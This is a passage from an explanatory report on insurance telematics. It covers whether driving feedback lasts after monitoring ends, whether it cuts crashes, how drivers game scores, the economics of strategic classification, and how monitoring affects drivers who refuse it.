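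| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.8 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

All three groups still differed significantly from the control group in overall score and time spent speeding. For hard braking and rapid acceleration, only the assigned goal group did. The other drivers had not necessarily relapsed. The standard feedback group braked hard 1.9 fewer times per 100 miles than the control group during the programme and 1.7 fewer times afterwards, and the later estimate is less precise because it uses six weeks of data rather than 12.

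Ebert and colleagues argue that these results should ease insurers' worry about customers who drive well for a few months, lock in a discount and then become less careful. But participants knew the app was still recording them, and the researchers were paying them $5 a week to keep it working. The results show that the gains outlasted the reward for safe driving, but not whether they would have outlasted the recording, which is what matters to an insurer that stops monitoring once it sets the price.

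Jin and Vasserman found that claims rose once drivers returned the device, when the recording and the chance to earn a discount ended together. This is compatible with the Pennsylvania result if recording alone keeps people careful. In the exit survey, 53% of the control group agreed that the study had helped them drive more safely, although they had received no feedback and no reward for safe driving. This is weak evidence for an effect of recording alone, since people may have agreed out of politeness. Habits may also fade over months rather than weeks, in which case six weeks was too short to detect the change.

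Other experiments suggest that gains may not last even while recording continues. Bolderdijk and Steg (2011) summarise one that they and others ran with five Dutch insurers. Young drivers could save up to €50 a month by keeping to speed limits, driving less and avoiding dangerous hours. A GPS unit recorded their speed before, during and after the period with discounts, and a website showed them their violations and the money they stood to save. The roughly 150 drivers offered the discount sped less than a control group, by a modest but significant amount. When the discount ended, their speeding rose again, according to the review of earlier research in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2025).

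Delgado and colleagues also kept recording for an average of 40 days after their experiment ended, and no group still used the phone significantly less than the control group. The confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a lasting fall in phone use of 40 seconds per hour in some groups, but the best estimates are all close to zero.

A later experiment had a more durable effect. *A randomized trial of behavioral interventions yielding sustained reductions in distracted driving* (Ebert, Xiong and Khan, 2024) studied 1,653 Progressive customers who used their phones for at least two minutes per hour of driving. Drivers who could earn points and compete on a weekly leaderboard reduced their phone use by 20.5%, and those who could also earn money reduced it by 27.6%. Both groups sustained these reductions for the remaining 25 to 65 days of their insurance rating period. A university announcement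 (Otto, 2024) describes the change as a habit that "stuck", but the insurer was still recording and rating these drivers, so this experiment also doesn't show what happens once monitoring ends.

Withdrawing a reward can even make driving worse. *FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Mortimer and others in which researchers switched financial penalties for drivers on and off. When the penalties stopped, the affected drivers relapsed and ended up driving worse than when they had started. One possible reason is that people who come to see careful driving as something they do for money see less reason to do it for nothing. If so, the small marginal reward in the Pennsylvania experiment would be an advantage, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

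### Drivers who open the app more

Telematics companies often compare customers who look at their feedback with customers who ignore it. This comparison is also subject to self-selection, because drivers choose how often to open the app just as they choose whether to sign up.

*Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* uses data on 498 new customers of a European insurer over 35 weeks. The policy offered no reward for a good score. The researchers divided drivers into four groups by their first-week score, and the group with the best scores spent the most time in the app. A simple comparison of frequent and infrequent users would therefore overstate the app's effect, because frequent users tended to be better drivers from the start.

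Few drivers improved over time. Of the 212 with at least eight weeks of scores, 30 had an upward trend that the researchers counted as significant. Their threshold was lenient (a P-value of 0.20 or less), and random fluctuation alone would produce about 20 such trends among 212 drivers.

Drivers with the lowest first-week scores tended to improve, and those with the highest tended to get worse. The researchers attribute this to how much room each group had to improve, but chance would produce the same pattern. Some drivers score badly in their first week because of an unusual trip or a traffic jam, and their next scores will be closer to normal whether or not they read any feedback. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a control group is the standard way to distinguish it from real improvement.

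Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which supplies the technology for many insurers' apps, published a much larger study of the same question. In *Motivating Safer Driving with Telematics*, Pinals, Kerin and colleagues followed 100,000 US drivers from their first month in a programme to their third. Among drivers who began with low scores, 63% of those who opened the app at least 20 times in the third month had improved, compared with 45% of those who never opened it. The frequent users cut phone distraction by 20%, hard braking by 9% and speeding by 27%.

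Frequent users of the app and non-users already differed in the first month. Among the low scorers, the typical frequent user spent 29 seconds per hour distracted by the phone, and the typical non-user 101 seconds. Frequent users also sped for 112 seconds per hour, compared with 178 for non-users. The company had no data from before enrolment and no control group. It also measured app use in the same month as the improvement, so some drivers may have opened the app more because their scores were rising. With 100,000 drivers, the differences between the groups are not due to chance, but statistical significance doesn't show what caused them.

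The Pennsylvania experiment contains a better test, because the random assignment also changed how often drivers looked at their feedback. Each weekly message linked to a page with more detail. Drivers who opened it more often improved more, but that comparison has the same flaw as the company's. Drivers with standard feedback opened the page in 19% of weeks, and those with goals in 25% or 26%, partly because their page showed a cartoon car that gained upgrades when they met a target. The extra visits brought no significant extra improvement. The difference in visits was small, and the standard group already had all four scores in its text messages, so this is only modest evidence that opening an app matters less than the company's figures suggest.

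### Does gentler driving mean fewer crashes?

Speeding is the most convincing stand-in for crash risk among the behaviours that changed, because a faster car gives its driver less time to react and hits harder. Even so, a 12% cut in speeding goes only so far. US government figures that Ebert and colleagues cite make speeding a factor in 12% of injury crashes and 28% of fatal ones. If those crashes fell in proportion to time spent speeding, the effect would be

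12% × 12% ≈ 1.4% fewer injury crashes

12% × 28% ≈ 3.4% fewer fatal crashes

This is only a rough guide, since the last few seconds of speeding that a driver gives up may be the safest ones.

Hard braking is more ambiguous because it is partly a sign of tailgating, though Ebert and colleagues point out that a sudden stop can also cause a rear-end collision. A driver who brakes more gently has become safer if they are leaving more space, but not if they are hesitating to brake when a child steps into the road. One of the experiment's weekly tips told participants to slam on the brakes whenever that would prevent a crash. Rapid acceleration is an even weaker predictor. In a study that Ebert and colleagues cite, drivers with high combined rates of harsh manoeuvres were only 7% more likely to crash in the following month.

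The behaviours also don't necessarily improve together. Delgado and colleagues found no change in hard braking in any of the groups that used their phones less. If phone use makes people brake late, reducing it should also reduce sudden stops. The reduction may have been too small to have a visible effect, but the result is a reason not to treat one measure as a summary of how carefully someone drives.

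Pinals and colleagues nevertheless predicted how the changes in behaviour would affect injuries. They fitted a statistical model to about 1,500 insurance claims and found that drivers who more often braked hard or handled their phones made more claims. From this they calculated that the improvements among frequent app users who had begun with low scores would mean 5.5% fewer injury claims. They state in a footnote that this assumes the link between these behaviours and claims is "entirely causal". Ebert similarly estimated for Penn Medicine that there could be 300,000 fewer crashes a year, about 5% of the national total, if every US driver enrolled in a programme like the one in the experiment.

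The Pennsylvania experiment can't confirm that estimate. In the exit survey, 5.2% of both the control group and the combined feedback groups reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks, but those weeks include the six before the feedback began. There were also so few crashes that the results are compatible with anything from a halving of crashes to an increase of about half.

Some evidence on actual crashes comes from company vehicles. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* describes a more than twenty-year-old study by Wouters and Bos of fleets whose drivers got feedback from a recorder in the vehicle. Their accident rate fell 20% overall relative to comparison vehicles, but the fall was statistically significant in only some fleets. An employee whose employer reads the recorder is also in a different position from an insurance customer.

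### How large would a crash experiment need to be?

Crashes are rare, so an experiment needs many drivers to detect a change in them. Stevenson and colleagues worked out the number for the FEEDBACK trial, an experiment with Australians aged 18 to 20 in their first year of driving alone. About 3% of such drivers have a crash that the police record in any six months. The researchers expect feedback and money to halve this to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of drivers in each group is

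n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of the control group that crashes and p₂ is the share of the feedback group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.015, n is about 1,530, or 3,060 drivers in total. Stevenson and colleagues calculated 3,068 and planned to recruit 3,610 to allow for dropouts.

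Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller effects need far larger experiments:

| Reduction in crashes | Share of drivers who crash | Drivers needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% to 1.5% | 3,060 |
| 30% | 3% to 2.1% | 9,600 |
| 10% | 3% to 2.7% | 96,500 |
| 5% | 3% to 2.85% | 396,000 |

A halving is optimistic, because it is much larger than the 30% effect on claims that Jin and Vasserman estimated, and the earlier Australian research behind it measured driving behaviour rather than crashes. If the true reduction is 10%, an experiment of this size has less than a one in ten chance of detecting it. Testing for Ebert's 5% would require about 400,000 drivers, and probably only a large insurer could recruit that many.

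The Australian design does solve a problem that the other experiments share, because it can measure crashes in both the control group and the feedback group without an app. Participants start with AU$120 and, for 20 weeks, lose AU$24 each month that they miss a personal target. Four weeks without feedback or penalties follow. The researchers then look up each driver's licence number in police crash records, which cover both groups equally. The same method could follow drivers after they delete the app. The project page at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) advertises for drivers aged 17 to 20, a slightly wider range than in the original plan.

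Economists at Dartmouth, Duke and Northwestern are running an experiment that tracks insurance claims. According to the registry entry, *Estimating price elasticity of risk-taking in an auto-insurance market*, it began in April 2026 and should end in March 2027. The researchers randomly vary the reward for safer behaviour and plan to measure how much risk-taking falls as the reward rises, and how much that reduces claims. They will then use the results to set prices in a second experiment.

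## Do drivers game the score, and does being watched make it less accurate?

Drivers can improve a driving score by driving more safely, by changing only what the device measures, or by keeping their worst driving out of the record. The last two are gaming, because they improve the score without making a crash less likely. Monitoring can also make a score less accurate without gaming, because the insurer sees how people drive when they know about the device but may have to predict how they will drive once it is gone.

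### Three ways to get a better score

The evidence that some drivers become safer is fairly strong. Feedback reduced speeding in Ebert and colleagues' Pennsylvania experiment, and speeding less usually makes driving less dangerous.

A driver could lower their hard-braking count without driving more safely. If a device logs an event whenever braking reaches 0.5 g, a driver who leaves more space will trigger fewer events, but so will one who follows just as closely and learns to stop at 0.45 g. The log looks the same in both cases. Chan and colleagues found that drivers made more claims if they braked harshly more often, changed speed sharply, reached higher top speeds or drove more at night. This link doesn't show what happens to claims when drivers try to lower their hard-braking count.

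Drivers can also respond to monitoring by taking more risks in ways that nobody records. For example, some American truckers sped more once electronic logs were used to enforce limits on their working hours.

Phone apps make it easier to avoid being scored because they have to guess who is driving. Actuarial Review's *Bumps in the Telematics Road* describes a couple who used an app from the US insurer Safeco for 90 days. The app scored hard braking, hard acceleration and the time of day. Because both of them had it, they often had to confirm who had been driving. The app sometimes recorded the husband as driving when he was in a plane on a runway. Customers need a way to correct such mistakes, but a driver can also use it to claim they were a passenger on a bad trip.

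Relabelling doesn't explain why phone use fell in Delgado and colleagues' experiment. But the experiment lasted only seven weeks, and the app can't show which corrections were false.

The best-documented way for drivers to avoid being measured is to leave the programme, which the rules usually allow. Jin and Vasserman found signs that drivers with disappointing results drop out early, as did Soleymanian and colleagues.

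Otherwise, there is little direct evidence on gaming. None of these studies counted how often drivers falsely claimed to be passengers, left their phones at home or braked too gently in an emergency. Gaming could be rare, or it could be common but undetected.

### Riskier drivers change more

In *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, Lee, Li and Liu (2025) studied how well temporary monitoring identifies risky drivers, using a year-long randomised experiment that an insurer ran with a major Asian car-rental firm. Drivers drove less harshly while monitored, and the riskier their usual driving, the more they changed.

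This pattern is harder to correct than a difference between younger and older drivers. An insurer knows its customers' ages and can adjust for each age group, but it doesn't know how they usually drive, which is what the device is meant to measure.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the problem. Three drivers usually have 2, 6 and 10 harsh events a week.

| Harsh events a week | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
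|---|---|---|---|
| Usual driving | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Monitored, if all three halve them | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Monitored, if they cut 0, 3 and 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If every driver halves their harsh events, the ranking stays the same. But if A, B and C cut 0, 3 and 7 events a week, B and C look equally safe, because C's four extra cuts cancel out the four extra events C usually has. If C cut 8, C would look safer than B despite being the riskiest driver.

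Knowing the average effect of monitoring doesn't solve this. In the halving case, monitoring removes an average of three events per driver. If the insurer adds three back to each driver, its estimates are 4, 6 and 8. The order is right, but A looks twice as risky as they really are and C looks a fifth less risky. C would avoid a surcharge that starts at nine events. In the other case, the average cut is 3.3 and the corrected figures are 5.3, 6.3 and 6.3, so B and C are still tied.

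Lee and colleagues found that an insurer can more than double its misclassification rate if it allows for the monitoring effect but ignores how that effect is linked to the way people usually drive. Its classification then becomes less effective than the traditional one based on customers' profiles, and sensitive to which customers choose monitoring. "More than double" is a relative figure, and a rise from 5% of drivers to 10% would matter much less to an insurer than a rise from 20% to 40%. A rental firm in Asia is also a different setting from an American household's policy, where the same person drives the same car for years.

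Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot study to estimate how the monitoring effect varies with usual driving. They found that a firm that corrects for this relationship can classify drivers better than the traditional method does. In the toy example, a pilot would show that monitoring halves the counts, so doubling them would recover 2, 6 and 10. But no formula could separate B from C in the bottom row, because their counts are identical. A pilot also needs a record of how people drive when they aren't reacting to the device, which is hard to get if everyone has to know about the recording.

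After the device was switched off, most drivers kept part of their improvement, which Lee and colleagues attribute to habit. Others drove worse than they had before monitoring, possibly because it had weakened their own motivation to take care, an effect economists call crowding out. Jin and Vasserman estimated the effect of monitoring using claims made after it ended, so lasting habits would make their estimate too small and crowding out would make it too large. If American policyholders resemble the drivers in this experiment, the estimate is more likely to be too small.

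The problem mainly affects insurers that monitor for a few months and then fix the price. An insurer that never stops monitoring prices the same driving that it records. If C has only three harsh events a week for as long as the device is running, three is the right number to use.

### Setting a rule that people will try to beat

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents who knew this would fill their homes with unread books.

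Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two players. The "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, aiming to classify them correctly by their original data. The "Contestant" then decides whether to change their own data, at a cost, to be accepted. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a person whom the rule would reject changes their data only if the cost is less than 2.

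An insurer does best by anticipating how drivers will game the score. Suppose it wants to give a $60 discount to drivers who naturally score above 70, and each extra point takes $6 worth of time and trouble to gain without making the driver any safer (these numbers are invented). If the insurer sets the bar at 70, drivers with natural scores between 60 and 70 will game the score to get the discount. If it sets the bar at 80, only the drivers it wanted to reward will get the discount, but those with natural scores between 70 and 80 will have to game the score to get a discount they already deserved.

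Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, as they do here and in the example of the books. Without such structure, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to a more modest goal, a rule that no small change would improve. When Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it classified them more accurately than a standard method, even when there was little gaming and the researchers were partly wrong about the costs.

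Insurers usually rely on secrecy instead. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study, for example, did not disclose its formula. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is fragile, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. A driver who sees a new score after every trip has many chances to work out the formula.

### When some people are better at gaming

Raising the bar worked in that example because every driver paid the same $6 a point. A driver who pays only $3 a point can gain up to 20 points for the same discount, so a natural score just above 60 is enough to clear a bar of 80. The insurer can no longer tell this driver from a safer one who finds gaming harder.

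Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, build this difference into their model. Each person has a natural action, η, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability, γ, which is how strongly they respond to a reward. The insurer observes only

x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight that its decision places on x, and m is how easy x is to manipulate in general. A high x can come from natural care or from skill at gaming. The more weight the insurer puts on x, the more of it is gaming.

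The insurer wants its estimate, βx, to be as close as possible to η. As an illustration, let η and γ be unrelated and vary by the same amount, measure both from their averages, and set m to 1. The error is then

βx − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η

and the average squared error, as a multiple of the natural variation between drivers, is β⁴ + (1 − β)². The table shows this error for four choices of weight.

| How the insurer chooses the weight | β | Average squared error |
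|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses data from before anyone knew about the score | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Allows in advance for how drivers will respond | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An insurer that trusts the original data does no better here than one that ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight helps a lot, but the best weight is lower still, because a smaller reward leads to less gaming and so to better data. Frankel and Kartik show that this holds generally in their model. In their own illustration, the original, re-estimated and best weights are 1, 0.7 and 0.6.

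An insurer would find it difficult to stick to the best weight, 0.59, because its new data would then suggest a weight of about 0.74. Using that higher weight would encourage more gaming. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes restraint even harder, since a firm that deliberately underuses its data is at a disadvantage. Henckaerts and Antonio simulated limits on price changes as a way to keep customers, but such limits would also weaken the reward for extreme scores, as a lower weight does.

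Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) shows that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their ability to game and less about their natural behaviour. Letting more observers see the same actions can therefore make those actions less informative to the original observers. If lenders also started using driving scores, for example, drivers would have more reason to game them, and the scores could become less useful to insurers for predicting claims.

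Scores may still rank drivers correctly when everyone inflates them, provided that safer drivers find it easier to raise theirs. But Lee and colleagues found that the riskiest drivers changed most, which pushes scores closer together.

### Rewarding real improvement

In these models, every change in the data counts as gaming, which is too pessimistic for driving. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can lead people to actually improve instead. In their main example, a teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. Cheating raises only the test score, looking up answers online raises only the homework score, and studying raises both. Studying can then be the best use of a pupil's time even if cheating is the quickest way to raise the test score.

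The same reasoning applies to a driver with a limited amount of effort to spend. The gains in this table are invented.

| Use of one hour's effort | Gain in braking score | Gain in acceleration score |
|---|---|---|
| Looking further ahead in traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Softening late stops | 4 | 0 |
| Relabelling bad trips as a passenger's | 5 | 5 |

If drivers can't relabel trips and the insurer scores only braking, softening late stops raises a driver's score by 4, while looking ahead raises it by 3. If the insurer adds the two scores together, looking ahead gains 6 and softening stops gains 4, so safer driving scores higher. But if drivers can relabel trips, no weighting of the two scores helps, because relabelling raises both more than looking ahead does.

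Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this. If people can improve their measurements by shifting effort from a desirable action to undesirable ones, no rule that rewards better measurements will produce the desirable action. If they can't, a simple weighted sum of the measurements is enough to produce it. An insurer in the first situation has to change what drivers can get away with, perhaps by checking suspicious trips against other data. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the lever missing from earlier work.

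Motor insurance has an advantage over the classroom because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan remark, the driver and the insurer both want to avoid an accident. Their model, by contrast, allows for people who care only about the score. A driver choosing between two equally easy ways to improve a score therefore has a reason to pick the safer one, but how well this works depends on the driver's understanding. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand the rule or how the things it measures affect one another. This probably describes many drivers, since they know that hard braking counts against them but not that the insurer cares about it mainly as a sign of something else.

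This approach conflicts with Frankel and Kartik's. Putting less weight on hard braking would reduce gaming, but it would also reduce the reward for leaving more space. An insurer that wants only to predict claims should use a lower weight than one that also wants to prevent crashes. How much lower depends on how much of the change in braking is real, which the driving studies haven't measured.

### Scoring phone use in Kenya

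*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested the theory on people in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that score applicants by how they use their phones, and an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the study. Some borrowers had already learned to exploit these scores. The paper cites a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

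Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and 1,557 people installed it. Each week the researchers randomly assigned every participant a "challenge":

- In control weeks, payment did not depend on phone use, so the app recorded natural behaviour.
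- In simple challenges, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. These payments showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
- In complex challenges, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly decided whether to reveal the formula.

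People who saw the formula also got a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. In one example from the study's online appendix (2026), the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. The average length of a call was among the hardest things to change. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, and people who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of about 9%.

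The researchers then compared two kinds of formula. They fitted the standard one as closely as possible to the control weeks, assuming that people would carry on as before. They designed the "strategy-robust" one to allow for the changes people would make in response. The table shows the two formulas for predicting a high income.

| Payment per action, US cents | Standard formula | Robust formula |
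|---|---|---|
| Text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0 | −0.12 |
| Call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |

The robust formula cut the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters but left the weight on calls nearly unchanged. It relied less on easily changed behaviour while still using that information.

The researchers measured error as the gap between each payment and the one the person's actual income or other characteristic called for. Across all the complex challenges, the standard formula's typical error was $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64 when people could see it, an increase of 23%. When people could see the robust formula, its error was $4.13, or 9.3% above the standard formula's error under secrecy. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put that 9.3% figure at about 8%. The robust formula's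 advantage is statistically significant for all the challenges together but not for income alone.

Secrecy protected the standard formula in this experiment because people guessed badly. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded when people didn't know it, compared with 75.4% when they did. But people had just a week to work out each challenge, and the researchers made sure that nobody faced a secret formula for a characteristic after seeing a formula for it. Customers of a real lender or insurer have months, and they can talk to each other.

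The researchers also simulated what happens if an organisation updates its formula whenever behaviour changes. In an example they designed to make manipulation severe, the formula never settled. It put a high weight on an easily changed behaviour, people exploited it, the next version dropped that weight, and the version after that restored it. Each version looked accurate on the latest data but failed once people responded to it. The robust formula's squared error in use was about 7, compared with more than 1,000 for the updated ones. Updating can work much better when manipulation is less severe, so the example shows a possible failure and doesn't predict what will happen to insurers.

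The Kenyan results don't transfer directly to driving. Phone use only weakly predicted income and intelligence, explaining about 3% of the differences between people. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so every change was gaming, whereas a driver who slows down to raise a score has become safer. The researchers had also discussed with participants how they might change each behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what people can do with clear instructions and a reward, but provides little evidence of how often drivers game a score unprompted.

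The method would still be useful to insurers. Drivers in Soleymanian and colleagues' study braked hard less often but did not drive fewer miles, which suggests that braking is easier to change than mileage. Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it is for people to change their texting and calling, but nobody has done the same for these driving behaviours. An insurer could do so by paying randomly chosen customers to change one behaviour at a time and measuring what else changes.

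### Why the score still predicted claims

Jin and Vasserman found that scores from the monitoring period predicted claims well after monitoring ended, which seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results. If monitoring makes the riskiest drivers hard to identify, their scores shouldn't be very useful for predicting later claims.

But a score can lose a lot of accuracy and still be useful. In the bottom row of the toy example, monitoring hides the difference between B and C, but the insurer can still see that A is safer than both. Jin and Vasserman compared drivers with different scores, but couldn't compare those scores with what the same drivers would have earned if they hadn't known about the device. Their result therefore shows that plenty of information survived, but not how much was lost. They also compared large groups, whose average claims can differ clearly even when the insurer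 has put many drivers in the wrong group.

The scores also measured different things. Lee and colleagues looked at harsh driving, which people can change from one trip to the next. The American insurer's score included mileage and night driving as well, which depend on where people live and when they work. A driver who works night shifts will probably still drive at night after returning the device. A score based on monitored driving also predicts later driving better if some of the improvement lasts.

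An insurer can also avoid part of the problem by setting prices from the number of claims that earlier customers with each score went on to make, without estimating how people usually drive. In the halving case, this prices every driver correctly. Drivers with one, three and five monitored events go on to make the number of claims expected of drivers who usually have two, six and ten, and the insurer charges them accordingly without knowing that anyone changed. In the other case, B and C both pay the average for drivers with three monitored events, so B pays too much and C too little, but the insurer's total income from them is about right.

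This may be the main reason the two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues show what goes wrong when an insurer treats monitored driving as a record of usual driving, and Jin and Vasserman show that monitored driving can predict claims even when it differs from usual driving. But the link between scores and claims holds only while customers respond to monitoring in the same way. If the insurer doubled its discount or published its formula, drivers might respond differently, and because claims are so rare, it could take years of new data to find out whether the link still held.

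## What happens to drivers who refuse monitoring or do not know of it?

Drivers who decline monitoring can still pay more, because once the safest customers have shown how they drive, an insurer may conclude that the rest are riskier than average. Some companies have also collected driving data from the cars and phone apps of people who never joined an insurer's programme. US authorities allege that many of these people did not know this was happening.

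### How unravelling works

Unravelling is when the lowest-risk drivers disclose their risk first, those who stay silent then look riskier, and eventually nearly everyone has to disclose. In an invented example, five drivers look identical to an insurer, but their expected claims are $700, $750, $800, $850 and $900 a year. The insurer makes no profit, so it charges each driver the average, $800. It then offers free monitoring that reveals each driver's expected claims, and charges monitored drivers exactly that amount.

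| Step | Price without monitoring | Who saves money by joining | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | The $700 and $750 drivers | $800, $850, $900 |
| 2 | $850 | The $800 driver | $850, $900 |
| 3 | $875 | The $850 driver | $900 |
| 4 | $900 | Nobody | $900 |

The $800 driver has no reason to join at first, because the price is $800 either way. When the two safest drivers leave the unmonitored pool, its average cost rises to $850, so joining becomes cheaper. Eventually only the riskiest driver still refuses, and the insurer can work out that driver's cost from the refusal alone.

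Now suppose each driver dislikes monitoring enough to pay $93 a year to avoid it. The $700 driver still joins, since $700 plus $93 is less than $800. The price for the other four rises to $825. The $750 driver stays out, because joining would be like paying $843. The process stops there, with one driver in five monitored. The four who refused each pay $25 more than before, although their driving has not changed.

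### Why it had not happened

In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, only about 10% to 20% of drivers finished monitoring, and the insurer did not raise its prices for the rest. To explain this, they built a model of how drivers choose an insurer, a level of cover and whether to be monitored. They fitted it to data on 283,000 customers in three neighbouring Midwestern states, using more than 50 million price quotes from the insurer and its competitors.

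The $93 in the example is Jin and Vasserman's estimate of the dollar value of the average driver's reluctance to be monitored, and equals about 12% of a year's premium. They inferred it by comparing what drivers could expect to gain from monitoring with how few signed up, so it covers everything that put people off, including privacy, the hassle of the device, the effort of driving carefully and any misunderstanding of the offer.

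The estimated cost to a driver of being monitored ranged from $10 to $187. It was lower for older and more educated people, and for safer drivers, which made safer drivers even more likely to sign up. But many safe drivers still disliked monitoring enough to refuse it, so a refusal was only weak evidence of bad driving.

Drivers are also reluctant to change insurers. The average driver gave up $284 a year, or 36% of the premium, by not taking a better offer elsewhere. The programme was open only to new customers, so a safe driver with another company had to overcome both this reluctance and the dislike of monitoring to join.

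With so few drivers joining, their departure barely changed the unmonitored pool. In the model, 15.6% of eligible customers chose monitoring, and they would have been 21% less risky than the others even without it. If the decliners' average cost is 1, the average for everyone is

0.156 × 0.79 + 0.844 × 1 ≈ 0.97

Drivers who decline monitoring therefore cost about 3% more than the average customer (1/0.97 ≈ 1.03). That is a small incentive compared with a $93 cost of joining.

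The insurer could have put more pressure on drivers to accept monitoring by adding a surcharge for refusing. Drivers could have responded by switching to another insurer, and no other insurer in the three states offered monitoring until the second half of 2016. Without competitors, the insurer could have used a surcharge to force everyone into monitoring, because liability insurance is compulsory in these states. Jin and Vasserman calculate that the most profitable policy would have combined a surcharge of only 2.7% for declining with a 22.1% discount for joining. The insurer actually added no surcharge and gave a 4.6% discount. They attribute the absence of a surcharge mainly to the insurer's wish to satisfy state regulators, some of whom disliked any price increase.

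Some of these obstacles to unravelling have weakened. Phone apps are less trouble than plug-in devices, and most large US insurers now have programmes. If competitors also charge more for refusing, a driver who objects to monitoring gains less by switching. But even in the highest surveys, only about a quarter of US drivers are enrolled, so unravelling is far from complete.

### Who gains from the programme?

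Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme produced a total gain of $13.3 a year per driver, or 1.7% of the premium, compared with having no monitoring. This average covers everyone in the market, including drivers who were never monitored. Drivers gained $11.6 and the insurer $7.9, while its competitors lost $6.2 as safe customers left them.

The calculation holds the price for unmonitored drivers fixed, as the insurer did. Refusers therefore cannot lose in the model, because the insurers absorb the cost if safe drivers leave the unmonitored pool. So the $11.6 is not evidence that refusers would be unharmed in a market where prices adjust.

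*Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) reaches a more pessimistic result, using a theoretical model with two insurers. When one adopts monitoring, the two may target different kinds of driver and compete less fiercely, so both can earn more while drivers end up worse off. Jin and Vasserman found that competitors lost money in their data, which does not fit this pattern, but their analysis assumed that competitors would leave their prices unchanged.

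### What if insurers had to share the data?

Regulators could require an insurer to share driving scores with its competitors, so that safe drivers could take their record anywhere. Jin and Vasserman conclude that this would reduce monitoring and leave drivers worse off. They argue that an insurer pays for the data with a discount for joining, then recovers the money by keeping part of what it saves on safe drivers. Someone who turns out to be 30% safer than expected may stay for a much smaller discount, because no other insurer knows how safe they are. If competitors could see the score, they would offer better prices, and the first insurer would have less reason to pay for the data.

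The table compares the insurer's actual prices with the prices that would have earned it the most, both with the data kept private and with the data shared.

| | Actual prices | Best prices, private data | Best prices, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Surcharge for declining | None | 2.7% | 0.8% or 1.6% |
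| Insurer's profit per driver per year | $46.5 | $61.2 | $49.3 |
| Drivers' yearly gain over actual prices | – | $4.7 | $2.2 |

(The paper gives both figures for the surcharge under data sharing.)

Sharing the data reduces monitoring from 4.4% to 3.4%, but the 4.4% is a hypothetical figure for an insurer that keeps its data private and charges the most profitable prices. Compared with what the insurer was actually doing, sharing slightly increases monitoring and leaves drivers $2.2 a year better off. So the case against sharing depends on believing that insurers would otherwise move towards the most profitable prices. If regulators or cautious managers prevent that, the model gives no reason to think that sharing would hurt drivers. Sharing also leads to a smaller surcharge for drivers who refuse monitoring than the most profitable prices with private data would.

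The result also depends on assuming that competitors receive complete data and trust it, although in reality each insurer assesses risk in its own way. Competitors are assumed to respond only by changing how much of the savings they pass on to monitored drivers, not by launching their own programmes, and drivers are assumed to look only one year ahead. Jin and Vasserman expect the main result to hold if competitors also monitor, but they did not model this. They suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer keeps the data to itself for a short time and then has to share it.

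### Discounts that raise the price

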